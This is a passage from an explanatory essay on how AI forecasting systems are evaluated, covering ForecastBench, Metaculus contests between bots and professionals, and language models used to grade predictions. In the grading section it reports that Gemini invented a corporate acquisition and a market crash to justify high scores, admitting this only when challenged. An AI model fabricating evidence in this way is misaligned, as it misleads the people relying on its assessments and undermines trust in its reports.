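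A system's measured accuracy also depends on the mix of questions. *Pitfalls* examined ForecastBench in 2025 and found that half of its 6,402 questions used two fixed templates to ask whether violence or unrest in some country would increase. Language models can quickly look up past figures for one question after another, so they may have an advantage on these questions that doesn't extend to unusual events. The institute agrees that market questions are in some ways a better test of human-like skill, but a system can answer those by copying the market price.

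Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* similarly objects that systems tied to market prices will move whenever the market does, whereas superforecasters sometimes rightly ignore the news. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by people, so it has a stake in the argument, and it admits that its own comparisons with language models use a small sample. The objection can still be tested, because systems that only copy the market should do no better than the prices available when they answered.

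### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus runs contests in which people and bots answer the same live questions. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), a bot called laertes won the seasonal Metaculus Cup that summer, the first win for an AI. In July, forecasters on Metaculus had estimated a 15% chance that a bot would win, which gave them a Brier score of 0.72.

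The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part. Only two of the ten best people in the spring were also in the top ten partway through the summer, and a bot that came third in the spring had fallen to around 40th. One win is therefore weak evidence that laertes is better than the people just behind it. The evidence that bots in general have become competitive is stronger. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, reports that bots held five of the top ten places in late August.

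Rankings also depend on who else is counted. In the spring Cup, a bot that Metaculus built from Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd of 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that it was also 33rd of the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which puts it in the bottom half of that group. Many of the other 1,076 had answered only a few questions and had little chance of a high total.

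### Professionals against bots

Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison. In the spring of 2026, ten professional forecasters and the bots answered the same 99 questions, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It chose a team of ten bots using their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compared the two.

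Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest figures alongside the earlier ones:

| Season | Professionals' average lead per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Metaculus bases these points on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points is like giving the correct answer 70% when the other team gives it 57%. A lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 70.2% when the other team gives it 70%.

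The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. But the published figures imply a margin of error of about six points in either direction, so either team could be ahead by several points. The spring result was more precise, with a margin of under four points. The gap narrowed substantially between mid-2025 and spring 2026, and the further narrowing in the summer could easily be chance.

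The spring results also show why counting wins is a poor way to compare forecasters. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, the margin was often larger, and the average scores were nearly equal.

### Why the two contests disagree

A bot can win the Cup in the same summer that professionals narrowly beat bots in a team comparison. The Cup goes to the best individual result among hundreds of entrants, which depends partly on luck. If ten bots and ten people were equally good, a bot would come first half the time. The team comparison averages out much of that luck.

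Combining forecasts also helps the bots. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the summer, and nine did in the spring, but as a team the bots nearly matched the professionals. Adding more bots does not always help. A team of all 274 summer bots trailed the professionals by 12 points because the weaker bots worsened the result.

The rules also differ. Cup entrants can revise their forecasts as news arrives, which suits a program that can update continuously. Metaculus doesn't require updates in its bot tournament, according to its announcement of the summer contest (Metaculus, 2026). The human forecasters differ too, since anyone can enter the Cup, while Metaculus selects its professionals for their track records.

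Some developers prefer to cite their profits. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Market prices already reflect other people's forecasts, so a real profit of that size would be strong evidence of forecasting skill. But the founder reported the profit himself, and developers whose bots lost money have less reason to report their results. Some of the profit may also come from speed, since a bot can look for mispriced contracts in hundreds of markets at once.

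*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. That fits the live results if "traditional" means questions that resolve within months and have clear answers. Alexander adds that other kinds of questions still need testing, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Good scores also did not make him trust every forecast. When two systems gave a 1% and a 2.2% chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, he decided that the question was outside their expertise.

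Alexander quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events. The live results so far are consistent with that. Anyone grading the prediction will need to know how large a lead counts as meaningful, and it would be better to decide this while the teams are still level.

### Language models as graders

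Language models can also grade predictions, which would make audits like Arb's much cheaper. Spicer, who works at the forecasting organisation Sage, tried this on a newspaper article by Isaac Asimov. Arb had listed 14 technology predictions from the article, and Spicer's model listed 15. A language model matched ten predictions between the two lists. Seven of those ten got the same score from the model as from Arb.

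This is encouraging but weak evidence. With only ten cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Spicer had also adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's. A fair test would keep the instructions unchanged and use a different article. Even perfect agreement would show only that the model could imitate Arb's graders, some of whose verdicts were questionable.

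GPT-4o was also inconsistent in what it counted as a prediction. It found between 6 and 17 in the same article on different runs, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. A newer model, o1, found between 12 and 17. This variation could change a hit rate as much as the grading does.

Models grade more accurately when questions have clear resolution criteria. The automated grader tested by Bosse and colleagues in 2026 made 4 errors in 100 questions, although with a sample that size the true rate could be from about 1% to 10%. An earlier study cited in *Pitfalls* put the error rate of a search-based grader at 1–5%. Those rates are low, but they matter when systems have similar scores. If a grader gets 4% of the answers wrong at random, a forecaster who is certain and right every time will score 0.04 instead of 0. On BTF-3, the top two systems are about 0.005 apart.

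Vague predictions also make it easier for a model to invent evidence. In *AI predictions 2025 report card*, Taylor-Watt asked three AI assistants to grade 16 predictions about AI, each out of 10, and added a personal grade after reading theirs.

| Grader | Average of the 16 grades | Overall grade given |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6.1 | 6 |
| Claude | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemini | 7.9 | 8 |
| Taylor-Watt | 6.1 | 6.8 |

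One of the predictions was that Microsoft or Amazon would buy a major AI start-up. ChatGPT gave it 1 and Claude gave it 0, but Gemini gave it 10, citing Microsoft's $9.5 billion purchase of Synapse AI, a company that did not exist. Gemini also gave a 9 to a prediction about the AI investment bubble, citing a market crash that never happened. When Taylor-Watt challenged it, Gemini responded that its search results ended in August and that it had made up events for the rest of the year.

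Replacing those two grades with Taylor-Watt's would lower Gemini's average to 7.0, so the invented events account for only half of the gap between the two graders. The rest came from more generous readings of real events. A reader who saw only the overall grade of 8 could not have detected either problem. Claude and Taylor-Watt also gave overall grades higher than the averages of their own marks, which is a reason to calculate totals instead of asking a grader for an impression.

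### When one model forecasts and grades

A language model that grades its own forecasts isn't necessarily independent of them, even though it has no reputation to protect as Kurzweil did. The same error can affect both the forecast and the grade. For example, a model that relies on an unreliable website may use it to predict an event, and later use it again to record that the event happened.

Errors of this kind are worse than random ones because they favour the forecaster. If a system gives its preferred answer 90% on each of 100 questions and is right on 80 of them, its true Brier score is 0.17. An unrelated grader who gets four answers wrong at random will raise that to about 0.19. A related grader whose four errors are all on questions the system got wrong will lower it to about 0.14. Both graders are 96% accurate, yet the difference between the scores they produce is larger than the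 gap between first and last place on BTF-3.

Real cases are unlikely to be that extreme, and using another model from the same developer may reduce the problem. But such models often share training data and methods, so they may share mistakes. A model from a different developer is a better choice, though it could still rely on the same websites. The close agreement between two AI systems about colds in 2040 is limited evidence because they may have used the same articles and reasoned from them in the same way.

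The conflict is greater when the predictions are about AI. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scored their own ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, with a lot of help from two AI models. A model's information about what newer systems can do may be outdated, and its developer would benefit from a generous assessment of its products. Neither problem necessarily affects the results, but a person should check the sources behind each grade.

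An organiser can make an AI grader more independent by giving it only the question, the resolution criteria and dated sources, without the forecast or the forecaster's name. People can then grade a random sample without seeing the model's verdicts. The sample should include questions on which the forecaster did unexpectedly well, since errors shared by the forecaster and the grader would show up there. ForecastBench's template questions avoid much of this problem because a program can resolve them by comparing two published numbers, without a language model.
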